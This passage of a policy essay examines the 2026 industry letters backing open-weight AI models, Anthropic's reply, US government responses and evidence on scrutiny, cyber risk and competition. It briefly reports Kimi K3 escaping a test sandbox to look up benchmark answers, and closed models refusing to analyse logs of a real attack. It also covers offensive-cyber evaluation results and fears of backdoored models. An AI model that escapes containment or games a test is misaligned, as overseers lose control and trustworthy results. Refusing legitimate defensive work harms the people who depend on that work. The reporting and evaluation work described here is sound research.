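The arguments changed along with the signers. The 2026 signers did not repeat LAION's argument about reproducing experiments or its "moral imperative" to keep models open. They mentioned universities mainly as organisations that could build on models, and researchers as people who test models or need computing power. LAION had used "open source" in the strict sense, while the 2026 signers wrote about open weights and did not ask developers to publish anything else.

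National leadership replaced scientific openness as the argument for open weights. Mozilla, Hugging Face, EleutherAI, Red Hat, Mistral and the German company Black Forest Labs had signed the November 2025 letter on European sovereignty, and by early August 2026 they had also signed the July letter in support of "American sovereignty and prosperity". The two positions are compatible if sovereignty means that a French ministry and a hospital in Ohio can each run a model on their own machines, but they are harder to reconcile if it means that one country leads.

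The final list also includes Siemens and SAP from Germany, Nokia from Finland and the Chinese computer maker Lenovo. A week before the letter, President Xi Jinping argued for openness at an AI conference in Shanghai, calling for global cooperation and urging countries not to stretch the idea of national security too far. Lichtenberg observed that this made it awkward for American companies to present openness as an American cause.

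## Replies to the July 2026 letter and what Washington did

Anthropic, the most prominent AI developer not to sign the July letter, replied on 27 July that it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, though it did want compulsory safety tests for the most capable ones. On 4 August the White House left open models out of its framework for testing AI before release. The administration also backed away from the sanctions and trade bans it had discussed imposing on Chinese developers, while members of Congress proposed narrower limits on the government's own use of Chinese models. The signers broadly got what they wanted, but the letter's effect is hard to isolate because several signers had also lobbied officials in private and the White House was expecting a visit from President Xi Jinping.

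### Anthropic's answer

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote *Our position on open-weights models* after reports that officials might ban American companies from using Chinese models. Some people had accused Anthropic of wanting such a ban to protect its business. Amodei called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and described two dangers that a ban would not remove.

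He mainly feared that an authoritarian government would build more powerful AI than the United States has and use it for permanent military superiority or extreme repression, whether or not it published the weights. The most dangerous model might be one that China trained in secret and gave only to its army and security services.

His second fear was that people would use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models themselves would have serious alignment problems. He thought open weights might increase these risks, because developers lose control of them after release. But he argued that stopping American businesses from using the models would not help, since legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the attackers.

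That is a good argument about attackers, but some officials were worried about harm to American businesses that use Chinese models. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) describes a push within the government to warn companies that these models might be insecure or contain backdoors. In that case, keeping a business away from the model would protect it.

Amodei asked for three other measures:

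1. Stop selling China powerful chips and chipmaking equipment, and crack down on smuggling and other ways around the controls.
2. Deter industrial-scale distillation, which he said could bring Chinese models to within a few months of the best American ones.
3. Require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and exempt less capable ones, such as those from start-ups and universities.

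He agreed with much of the letter. He accepted that open weights widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition, at least for some uses. Like the signers, he wanted targeted legal and commercial measures against the misuse of distillation.

Amodei rejected two claims that he attributed to the signers: that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. The word "necessarily" was his; in the passage that Willison quotes, the signers wrote only that open models allow many people to look for vulnerabilities and develop safeguards. They still disagreed, because Amodei thought the opposite of each claim was at least as likely. He expected biology to favour attackers. A capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while developing and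 distributing a defence would take years. The signers had limited their argument about defenders to cyberattacks, so it did not address this concern.

Supporters of open models could cite a recent cyberattack in their favour. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, closed models refused to analyse the attack logs on security grounds, and Hugging Face instead used open models that it could run itself, according to Axios.

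The two texts conflict most over Amodei's compulsory tests, which the signers did not mention. A developer whose open model failed would have to fix it before release or keep the weights private. Amodei mentioned research into training methods that might make open models safer, but unless such methods work, his tests would stop some open releases. He could support that and still truthfully say he opposed a ban on open models as a category. The tests would also have to be global, as he admitted, so China would have to take part.

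Anthropic had a commercial interest in the dispute because it sells access to closed models. The New York Times reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had pushed for restrictions on Chinese rivals on national security grounds, according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. That report does not contradict Amodei's denial, because the restrictions could have been chip controls or penalties for distillation. An anonymous source told Axios that leading AI laboratories "or their allies" brought the administration an idea for banning open-source models every three to five months. That claim is harder to reconcile with the denial, but the source named no company, and an ally's proposal may not be the company's own.

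### Other replies

OpenAI backed both sides to some extent. Two days before the letter, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. But an OpenAI spokesperson said that Chinese progress was "not an argument against openness". The company wanted a national framework for the government to evaluate new models quickly, but had not explained how open models would fit into it. Its signature on the letter is therefore little evidence of what it was asking for in private.

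"Pacing the Frontier", the petition by employees of AI companies, came out on 28 July and asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for a slowdown. According to Willison, it had 1,324 signers, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company's researchers had helped shape the text, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026).

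The petition matters to open models because a government could slow a company's next training run but could not recall a model that people had already downloaded. The more capable the published models are, the less a later slowdown would achieve. Controls on large data centres could still limit what people did with those models, since automated frontier research needs a lot of computing power.

Two articles on the legal and policy site Just Security proposed different ways to treat Chinese models. *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, which mentions the industry letter, favours a combination of tests and restrictions aimed at Chinese models. *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* would test all models, whatever their country of origin, for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control. Developers might have to pass these tests before selling in the American market. That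 requirement would give foreign developers a reason to cooperate, which Amodei's proposal lacked. But it has the weakness he saw in a ban, because an attacker can still download the weights of a model that American companies are barred from selling.

Nearly 200 American start-ups made a separate appeal to President Trump and, unlike the signers of the industry letter, named China. *Startups urge Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 24 July that the start-ups had warned that a ban on Chinese open-weight models would kill hundreds of start-ups and hand the market to Anthropic. Y Combinator supported both appeals. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on technology, also told Axios that losing all the Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research".

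### What officials had considered before the letter

The Trump administration had debated restrictions on Chinese models for at least a year. In 2025, according to Axios, officials considered four measures:

- adding several Chinese AI laboratories to the Entity List
- a security advisory that would have discouraged American companies from using Chinese models
- an executive order allowing companies to host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches
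- supply chain rules aimed at Chinese open models, which the Commerce Department circulated in draft within the administration

Colleagues who feared that regulation would stifle innovation blocked all four. By July 2026 some of those colleagues, including the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan, had left, and the release of Kimi K3 gave supporters of restrictions another chance.

The complaint about distillation was also older than Kimi K3. In a memo of 23 April, Michael Kratsios, the president's chief science and technology adviser, had accused foreign companies of exploiting American models (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models*). When Kratsios accused Moonshot AI in July, he also wrote that legitimate distillation "plays a vital role" in open innovation, but he called large-scale, covert distillation meant to steal American technology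 unacceptable. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent likewise threatened sanctions only for covert, industrial-scale distillation that amounted to theft.

Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) interpreted these statements as distinguishing small-scale or authorised distillation, which the government accepted, from operations that used fraudulent accounts, evaded access limits or broke a company's terms. Under that distinction, the government would probably not accept large-scale training on a competitor's answers in breach of its terms, a case the signers had left open.

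Officials disagreed about how urgent the problem was. On 23 July the American and British government institutes that test AI reported that Kimi K3's cyber capabilities were significantly below those of other leading models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick played down the model the same day, and the White House adviser David Sacks wrote that the "Kimi Panic" had to stop, according to WIRED. Bessent and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, took a harder line. Proposals from all sides went through Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, whose decision was usually final.

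No one had formally proposed a restriction by 24 July, but the Commerce Department could act without a public proposal. It had imposed the June controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by informing Anthropic that it needed a licence to export them to any foreign person (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). On the day of the industry letter, Uren (2026) wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that the administration seemed certain to add some Chinese companies to the Entity List.

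### The testing framework of 4 August

In early June Trump had signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework under which the government would test advanced models before release. Officials presented the framework to companies on 4 August. It covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), though neither condition is clearly defined. Under the framework, a developer gives the government 30 days to review the model, stores it in a high-security environment, limits which employees can use it and logs their access.

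The framework's definition excludes open models, and the White House added that nothing in the framework should be interpreted as restricting them after release. Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, described the exemption as applying to open models made by American companies. Whether it is limited to American models matters little in practice, because the framework depends on voluntary cooperation, which a Chinese developer has little reason to offer.

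Suppose two American companies train equally capable models, and either model could help someone attack a power grid. One plans to sell access from its own servers, and would be expected to wait for the review even though it could still correct a mistake after release. The other plans to publish its weights, and could do so without waiting, although it could never take them back. Amodei's proposal would treat the two alike. The exemption makes more sense as a way to help American open models compete than as a judgement about risk.

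Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told Axios (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026) that the administration seemed to fear a closed AI oligopoly more than Chinese competition. Venkatasubramanian thought the exemption could help Chinese open-source companies too. Joseph Hoefer, who works for a lobbying firm, said officials were still separately negotiating limits on Chinese models.

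The exemption may not last, because officials told companies at the 4 August meetings that they were considering adding open-weight models to the framework, according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*. The White House had not published the framework's text by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. A coalition of left- and right-wing groups asked for its publication, and Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, noted that open-source developers had largely been left out of the preview. They had to rely on press reports to learn that they were exempt.

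On 29 September Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary safety accord. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). An auditor might examine how a company decides to release its model weights, but none of the three is a limit on releasing them.

### Sanctions on hold and bills on government use

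Wiles, Bessent and Lutnick spent weeks debating stronger action against Chinese open models, according to the New York Times report that The Decoder summarises. They considered banning American cloud companies from doing business with the Chinese developers, as well as the sanctions and blacklisting that Bessent had threatened. After an outcry from Silicon Valley, the administration turned to making American models more competitive.

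In August, Bessent was still asking in public whether Chinese developers were "using stolen materials", CNA's *Chinese AI models at the centre of growing divide in Silicon Valley* (2026) reported. But by 15 October the government had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation or issued a comprehensive new policy on the practice, according to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026).

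In October Anthropic said that new defences against distillation had cut by 90 to 99% the amount of its models' reasoning that outsiders could extract, and that it had banned tens of thousands of accounts. Sacks suggested that such defences reduced the need for the government to step in. The letter's signers had recommended commercial measures of this sort, though Anthropic had refused to sign.

Congress concentrated on the AI models that the government itself buys and uses. On 1 October Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Nick LaLota introduced the China FIREWALL Act, which would bar federal agencies from buying or using AI models from "foreign entities of concern". Agencies would also have to remove such models from existing systems and could not buy software built on them. The bill makes limited exceptions for law enforcement, national security and security research.

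Section 1651 of the Senate's annual defence bill would impose a similar ban on the Defense Department. It names ten Chinese developers, including Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba, and extends to derivatives, including models distilled from Chinese ones. If an American start-up fine-tuned one of Alibaba's open models to summarise maintenance reports, the department could not use the product. Neither measure had become law when Zhou wrote. Both would leave private companies free to use Chinese models, although a company that sells to the government might avoid them to keep its products eligible.

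The Commerce Department did act on chips on 16 November. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that its interim final rule restricts sales of American AI chips to outside data centres in countries under US arms embargoes and requires licences for five more countries. The rule was meant to stop Chinese AI companies from using advanced chips remotely (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026).

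The rule is close to Amodei's first request and does not restrict model weights, though it may leave Chinese developers with less computing power to train their next open models. Amodei's statement probably did not prompt the rule. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called it the first policy response to the scandal around Jensen Huang, who had just left as Nvidia's chief executive.

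### The letter's effect

The signers' main request was to avoid "premature restrictions", and the government's decisions largely fit it.

| Measure | Before 24 July | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| General ban on publishing powerful weights | No reported plan | None |
| Sanctions or Entity List action against Chinese developers | Publicly threatened | On hold; none over distillation by 15 October |
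| Testing before release | Voluntary framework in preparation | Applies to closed models only |
| Limits on government use of Chinese models | Under discussion | Two proposals in Congress |
| Controls on chips | Already in force | Tighter from November |

But the match between the letter's requests and what Washington did is weak evidence of influence. According to a discussion published by the Council on Foreign Relations, nobody in Washington was pushing to ban open-weight models as such, and officials were worried about Chinese models, most of which happened to be open. If so, the signers were certain to get part of what they asked for. It is harder to tell whether they helped to stop measures against Chinese developers, which they had never mentioned.

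The request about distillation came too late to explain the government's position, because Kratsios had already distinguished legitimate distillation from theft. It is less clear whether the letter influenced the exemption for open models. According to Ramkumar, officials finished the framework in the days before 4 August, so they could have read the letter first, but they could also have settled the exemption weeks earlier. Nobody outside the administration can tell without the drafts. The timing is most consistent with influence on the retreat on sanctions, which followed the outcry and was contrary to what Uren and others had expected.

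There is no sign that officials credited the letter. Neither WIRED's account of the main decision-makers nor The Decoder's summary quotes an official citing it. The framework might have explained why open models were exempt, but the White House kept it secret.

The signers' private lobbying is the most obvious rival explanation. Executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta made their case through messages, phone calls and video conferences, according to The Decoder. Huang met Trump and Lutnick the week before officials presented the framework, and Nvidia staff took part in meetings about it, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The companies had enough access to make the same case without the letter, though it may have made their appeals more persuasive by showing how many companies agreed.

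Factors other than the letter favored the same outcome. Sacks had direct access to Trump and had already weakened parts of the June order. The government's tests suggested that Kimi K3 was less dangerous than many had feared. Officials had rejected similar measures in 2025, a year before the letter.

Diplomacy could also explain the delay. People in the industry told the New York Times they expected no hard measures before Xi's visit, planned for September. The visit alone does not explain why there was still no Entity List action in mid-October, but the two countries had another summit coming in November.

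The companies' campaign as a whole probably helped delay action against Chinese developers, since the New York Times reports that the change of course came after the outcry. Public evidence does not show whether the letter itself changed any decision, because its effect cannot be separated from that of the phone calls, the meetings and the start-ups' appeal.

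## The letters' shared claims tested against evidence

The letters from 2023 to 2026 repeatedly claim that public scrutiny makes AI models safer, that open models help defenders at least as much as attackers, that they increase competition and reduce dependence on a few companies, and that the proposed rules would stop open releases or drive developers away. The evidence best supports the competition claim, at least on price. Researchers have learned a good deal about models from public scrutiny, but it does little to improve the safety of copies that people have already downloaded. By late 2026, the evidence on cyberattacks suggested that open models helped attackers more than defenders. The claim about the proposed rules has hardly been tested, because most of them never took effect in the form the signers opposed.

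### Public scrutiny

The argument is that once a developer publishes a model, more people can examine it, some of them find faults, somebody corrects the faults, and the corrections reach the people who use the model. Supporters point to open source software such as the operating system Linux, where this happens routinely. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that the project that maintains the core of Linux fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in October 2026 alone. A programmer who finds such a fault can point to the lines of code responsible, someone rewrites them, and computers around the world install the update.

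The first step works only partly for AI models, because nobody can read weights as a programmer reads code. Outsiders usually lack the training data too. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases, and none came with the information about data called for by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of open source. Lambert's *Open Language Models* (2026) names EleutherAI's Pythia and the Allen Institute's OLMo among the more open models, published with their data and code, but neither is on Lambert's timeline of key open-weight models.

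The claim is strongest for finding faults, because some safety research cannot be done through a chat window. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), mentions that some of the work of the institute's Model Transparency team requires access to model weights. Pythia is a clear example, since its users study saved stages of training that customers of a closed model never see.

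Outsiders can sometimes examine closed models closely too. In July 2026 the British institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 before Moonshot had published the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) explains that the hosting setup limited them to a selection of their tests, so their overall estimate for K3 was less certain than for other models. But they tested American closed models with the system-level safeguards switched off, which ordinary customers cannot do. Governments can evidently get deep access when a developer cooperates, so open weights matter more to researchers whom no developer would invite.

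The comparison with Linux fails when a fault needs correcting, because a corrected model does not replace the copies people already have. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that even an effective safeguard does not ensure safety by itself, because developers differ in whether and how they adopt it. The number of modified models makes this worse. Alibaba's Qwen models alone had 151,448 derivatives on Hugging Face by the summer of 2026, with around 200 more appearing every day, according to figures quoted by Constellation Research. If Alibaba corrected a fault in Qwen, the maker of each affected derivative would have to repeat their training on the corrected version or keep the fault.

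Many people also keep using old models. No model from 2026 was among the 25 most downloaded on Hugging Face between January and August that year, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026). Automated systems account for some of those downloads, so download counts are a poor measure of how many people use a model, but an automated system that keeps fetching an old model does not get the correction either.

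Kimi K3's history shows how far scrutiny can help. The two institutes reported in July that its safeguards had not stopped it from attempting offensive cyber operations. In August it drew more criticism for escaping from a sandbox (a sealed-off test environment) to look up a benchmark's answers online. Two months later Moonshot released an upgraded version, Kimi K3.1 Pro. Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the company had removed material about cyberattacks from the new model's training. The criticism may have contributed to that decision, but Moonshot said it did so because it did not want to push the limits of what freely available models can do.

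Scrutiny is worthwhile because it can make the next model safer than it would otherwise be. It does not repair the current model, though the comparison with Linux suggests that it would.

### Defenders and attackers

The 2026 industry letter's argument about defenders supports open weights only if open models give defenders something closed models do not, and if that benefit is at least as large as what attackers gain.

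In 2024 nobody could say whether it was. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed a way to find out. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists its six steps, which amount to the following:

1. Specify the threat, meaning who might do what with the model.
2. Work out how large the risk is without open models.
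3. Work out how well existing defences deal with it.
4. Produce evidence of how much the published weights add.
5. Judge how hard it would be to defend against the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that research on cyberattacks and biological weapons was insufficient to measure the marginal risk of open models. Earlier studies had disagreed partly because they covered different steps of risk assessment and made different assumptions. The finding therefore did not support claims that the risk in these two areas was either low or high.

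Government evaluators have since completed part of the fourth step for cyberattacks. In November 2025 CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, then the most capable Chinese model, still lagged behind the leading American ones. By July 2026 the gap had narrowed. AISI tested models on 70 short hacking tasks and "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network whose 32 steps would take a human expert about 20 hours. The open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. In *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI likewise judged GLM-5.2, released in June, to be about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released in February.

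Kimi K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models, and it finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The two institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended business networks by itself if somebody gave it a way in. The simulated network had no active defenders, so a well-run company would be a harder target. K3 was also tested on 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, and it never achieved the most serious kind of attack, which lets the attacker run any code on the victim's machine. The best models achieved this for 20 of the flaws on average. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that K3 was much more reliable than GLM-5.2 in long attacks but had no verified successes on the hardest set of challenges.

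Open models add little to what attackers can do, because closed models are more capable. Much of the marginal risk comes instead from cheap use that nobody supervises. Attackers lose access to a closed model if its developer catches them, while AISI found that the safeguards on open models hardly hindered its tests and are often easy to remove. Open models are also cheaper to run. One long attempt at the simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

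Real attacks fit this picture. On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that attackers were combining automated hacking frameworks, which developers had built to test defences, with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers sell illicit access to closed models.

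The NCSC did not say how many attackers took each route, so its account does not show how much of the rise would have happened without open models. Attackers who lost one route could switch to the other, but developers can close only the resellers' accounts.

The attacks were also less sophisticated than one might expect from AI. The NCSC did not see attackers exploit any new kinds of weakness, and thought that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. For now, the frameworks are also noisy enough on a network that defenders can easily detect them.

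The best evidence on the defenders' side is still the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, where closed models refused to analyse the attack. *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company instead ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines to go through more than 17,000 recorded events, and finished in hours what would usually take days. The analysis sent none of the stolen credentials in the logs outside the company's systems. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, told Fortune (2026) that in the middle of an incident "you can’t have your tools refusing to examine malicious payloads".

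Hugging Face has an obvious interest in open models, but the example is good. The developers of closed models could prevent refusals by approving defenders in advance, but the defenders would still have to send sensitive logs to another company. Hugging Face wrote that the episode was not an argument against safety measures on closed models.

One organisation's success does not show whether attackers or defenders gain more overall. David Chismon, a senior NCSC technologist, expects AI to help attackers more in the short term, because autonomous defences are not yet mature enough to rely on. NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* argues that defenders can't use AI the way attackers can. An attacker loses little when an automated attempt goes wrong, while a defender's mistake may shut down the system they are trying to protect. This difference also applies to closed models, but it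 undermines the assumption that equal access produces equal benefits.

AISI's results suggest a different source of protection, the delay before open models catch up with closed ones, which NTIA had called the "policymaking runway". During that delay, defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro only 64 days behind the closed models on a broad index of abilities on the day its weights came out. Signers who want open models to match the best closed ones are in effect asking for the delay to be eliminated.

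Moonshot removed cyberattack material from K3.1 Pro's training data, with modest effect. On Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws, the published version solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with the material. The older K3 solved 33.3%, and DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, a rival open model, solved 85.7%. Others may be able to restore the missing knowledge through further training, as somebody did with the biology model Evo in 2024.

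These figures also show how much a model's assessed marginal risk depends on the model it is compared with. Compared with K3, the published version of K3.1 Pro solves nearly 48 percentage points more of the tasks. Compared with DeepSeek's model, it adds nothing, and even the uncut version would have added less than five points. If six developers in turn each publish a model that solves five points more than the best open model before it, each adds little, but together they add 30 points. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns of this kind of accumulation. A fixed baseline, such as the tools available at the start of a given year, would make it visible. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still do not compare models systematically with any baseline.

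Open models clearly help some defenders, especially those who have their own machines and whose logs contain secrets. The claim that open models help defenders at least as much as attackers is unproven, and for cyberattacks it looks doubtful for now. AISI warns against extending its results to other dangers, so those results do not rebut Dario Amodei's argument that biology favours the attacker.

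### Competition and dependence

If competition between hosts works as the signers expected, open models should be cheap and put pressure on the price of closed ones. The price differences are large. AISI compared the costs of pairs of open and closed models on hacking tasks that both models solved every time. The closed Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 a task, while the open GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In another pair, the closed Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and the open DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, about a forty-fifth as much. Mozilla, which has signed many of the letters, calculated in September 2026 that the best open model scored three points below the best closed model on a general index and cost 60% as much.

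It is harder to say how far open models have pushed down the price of closed ones. According to Mozilla, the lowest price for a model about as good as GPT-4 is roughly a sixtieth of what it was 45 months earlier, but better chips and training methods would have lowered prices anyway. Developers of open models can also raise prices, as DeepSeek did in August 2026, when it increased its charges for output by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6. When the weights are published, however, customers can switch to another host if one will run the model for less.

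Such hosts do real business. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of them, Fireworks, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day by August, twice what OpenAI's service for developers had handled at the end of March.

Customers were slow to take advantage of open models' lower prices. Nagle and Yue studied OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many models, from May to September 2025. Closed models handled almost 80% of the tokens and earned nearly 96% of the revenue, MIT Sloan reports, even though people who use OpenRouter are probably more willing than most to try open models. By August 2026, Mozilla found that eight of the ten most used models there by tokens had open weights. In the earlier study, OpenRouter accounted for only about 1% of the world's spending on running AI models, so neither result is strong evidence about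 large companies. In Mozilla's survey of developers, half used both kinds of model, and open ones were 12 percentage points less likely to reach production.

The claim about dependence is weaker because a few companies supply most of the popular open models. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 open language models and counted their Hugging Face downloads by the developer's home region.

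| Region | Total downloads by March 2025 | Total downloads by March 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 97 million | 1.15 billion | 11.9 times |
| United States | 177 million | 723 million | 4.1 times |
| Europe | 65 million | 163 million | 2.5 times |

Qwen alone had 942 million of the downloads, or 46%. It was also the basis of 69% of the new derivatives in February 2026, compared with 11% for Meta's Llama. In August Alibaba reported more than 3 billion Qwen downloads in six months, while Google had 418 million and Meta 227 million in 2026, according to Fortune (2026). Download counts overstate the use of small models, which automated systems fetch repeatedly, and can understate the use of models that a large company downloads once and runs for a year. But Lambert and Brand found the same shift in OpenRouter's data, where the Chinese share of open-model use rose from under 3% to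 over 70% in 14 months. Seven of the eight open models in Mozilla's top ten were Chinese.

American developers of open models are behind their Chinese competitors. Raschka calculates that on 3 December 2026 the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, matched what closed models had achieved 177 days earlier. For the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, the lag was 93 days. A start-up that wants the best open model therefore has little choice but to use a Chinese one.

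Users of an open model depend less on its developer than users of a closed model do, because they can keep using the copies they have. If Alibaba stopped publishing weights, models built on Qwen would still work, but they would fall further behind newer models until their makers switched to another model family.

Users of open models might well have another to switch to, because no region has kept its lead for long. European models, almost entirely Mistral's, at first had more than half of the downloads and derivatives. American models took the lead after Meta released Llama 3 in 2024, and Chinese models overtook them in 2025. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, gives a reason the Chinese lead may last longer: wide adoption helps developers improve their models, which leads to more adoption.

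The signers were right that open models offer lower prices and a choice of hosts. But users still depend on a few developers, and for many users those developers are now in China instead of the United States.

### Stopped releases and departures

The prediction that rules would stop open releases assumes that developers who publish weights would find some duties impossible or too expensive, and so would keep their models closed, leave the jurisdiction or give up. This can be tested only when a rule takes effect in roughly the form the signers objected to, which has seldom happened.

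Events in California barely test the letters' predictions. Because SB 1047 was vetoed, no company had to decide whether to obey it or carry out a threat to leave the state. SB 53 left out the duties that had prompted the predictions. The original licence clause of the AI Transparency Act applied to too few developers, and for too short a time, to provide useful evidence.

The EU comes closer, although the duties that began in August 2025 are much lighter for open models than those in the Parliament's draft. The duties also cover developers outside Europe, and leading ones kept publishing weights. Lambert's timeline lists GLM-5, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 between February and August 2026. After the European Commission gained the power to impose fines that August, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, and Amazon published the weights of Ergo on 1 December.

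These releases count against any prediction that European rules would end powerful open models. They do not show that the duties are easy to meet, because a developer can publish a model without complying. For example, a company in Beijing with no office in Europe may not worry much about a European fine.

The share of new derivatives built on European models fell from 58% in January 2024 to 4% in February 2026, and the last European entry on Lambert's timeline is Mistral's Mixtral, from December 2023. These figures are weaker support for the signers than they first appear, because European models lost their lead to Llama 3 in 2024, before the duties on general-purpose models applied.

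Supporters of the prediction could answer that the political deal of December 2023 scared off investors early, but the Act gives Llama and Qwen no advantage over Mistral in Europe, where all three must follow the same rules. Lambert and Brand explain Llama 3's success more simply, by its permissive licence and range of sizes.

The new duties applied for seven months of the year to March 2026, and downloads of European models still grew two and a half times over that year. Downloads are a poor measure of new releases, though, because people may have been downloading old models. The figure for Europe in *The ATOM Report* also covers only language models from two developers, Mistral and Hugging Face, so it leaves out Black Forest Labs' image models. A wider count reported in The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* gives developers in Britain 2.7% of downloads and those in Germany 2.4%.

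A better test would count the new open models European developers published before and after August 2025, and compare the change with that elsewhere. It would also have to look for models that developers finished but kept out of Europe, and find out why. Companies also withhold weights for commercial reasons, so their explanations would need checking.

The letters rarely mention that a developer might respond to a safety rule by changing the model and still publishing it. Moonshot removed cyberattack material from K3.1 Pro before publishing it, apparently without any law requiring this. The change can't have done much damage to the model's ordinary coding, since the published version scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, just behind the closed Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. A rule requiring reasonable effort of this kind need not stop a release, but one requiring the developer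 to rule out serious misuse would be far harder to satisfy, because the published model still solved four fifths of the hacking tasks.
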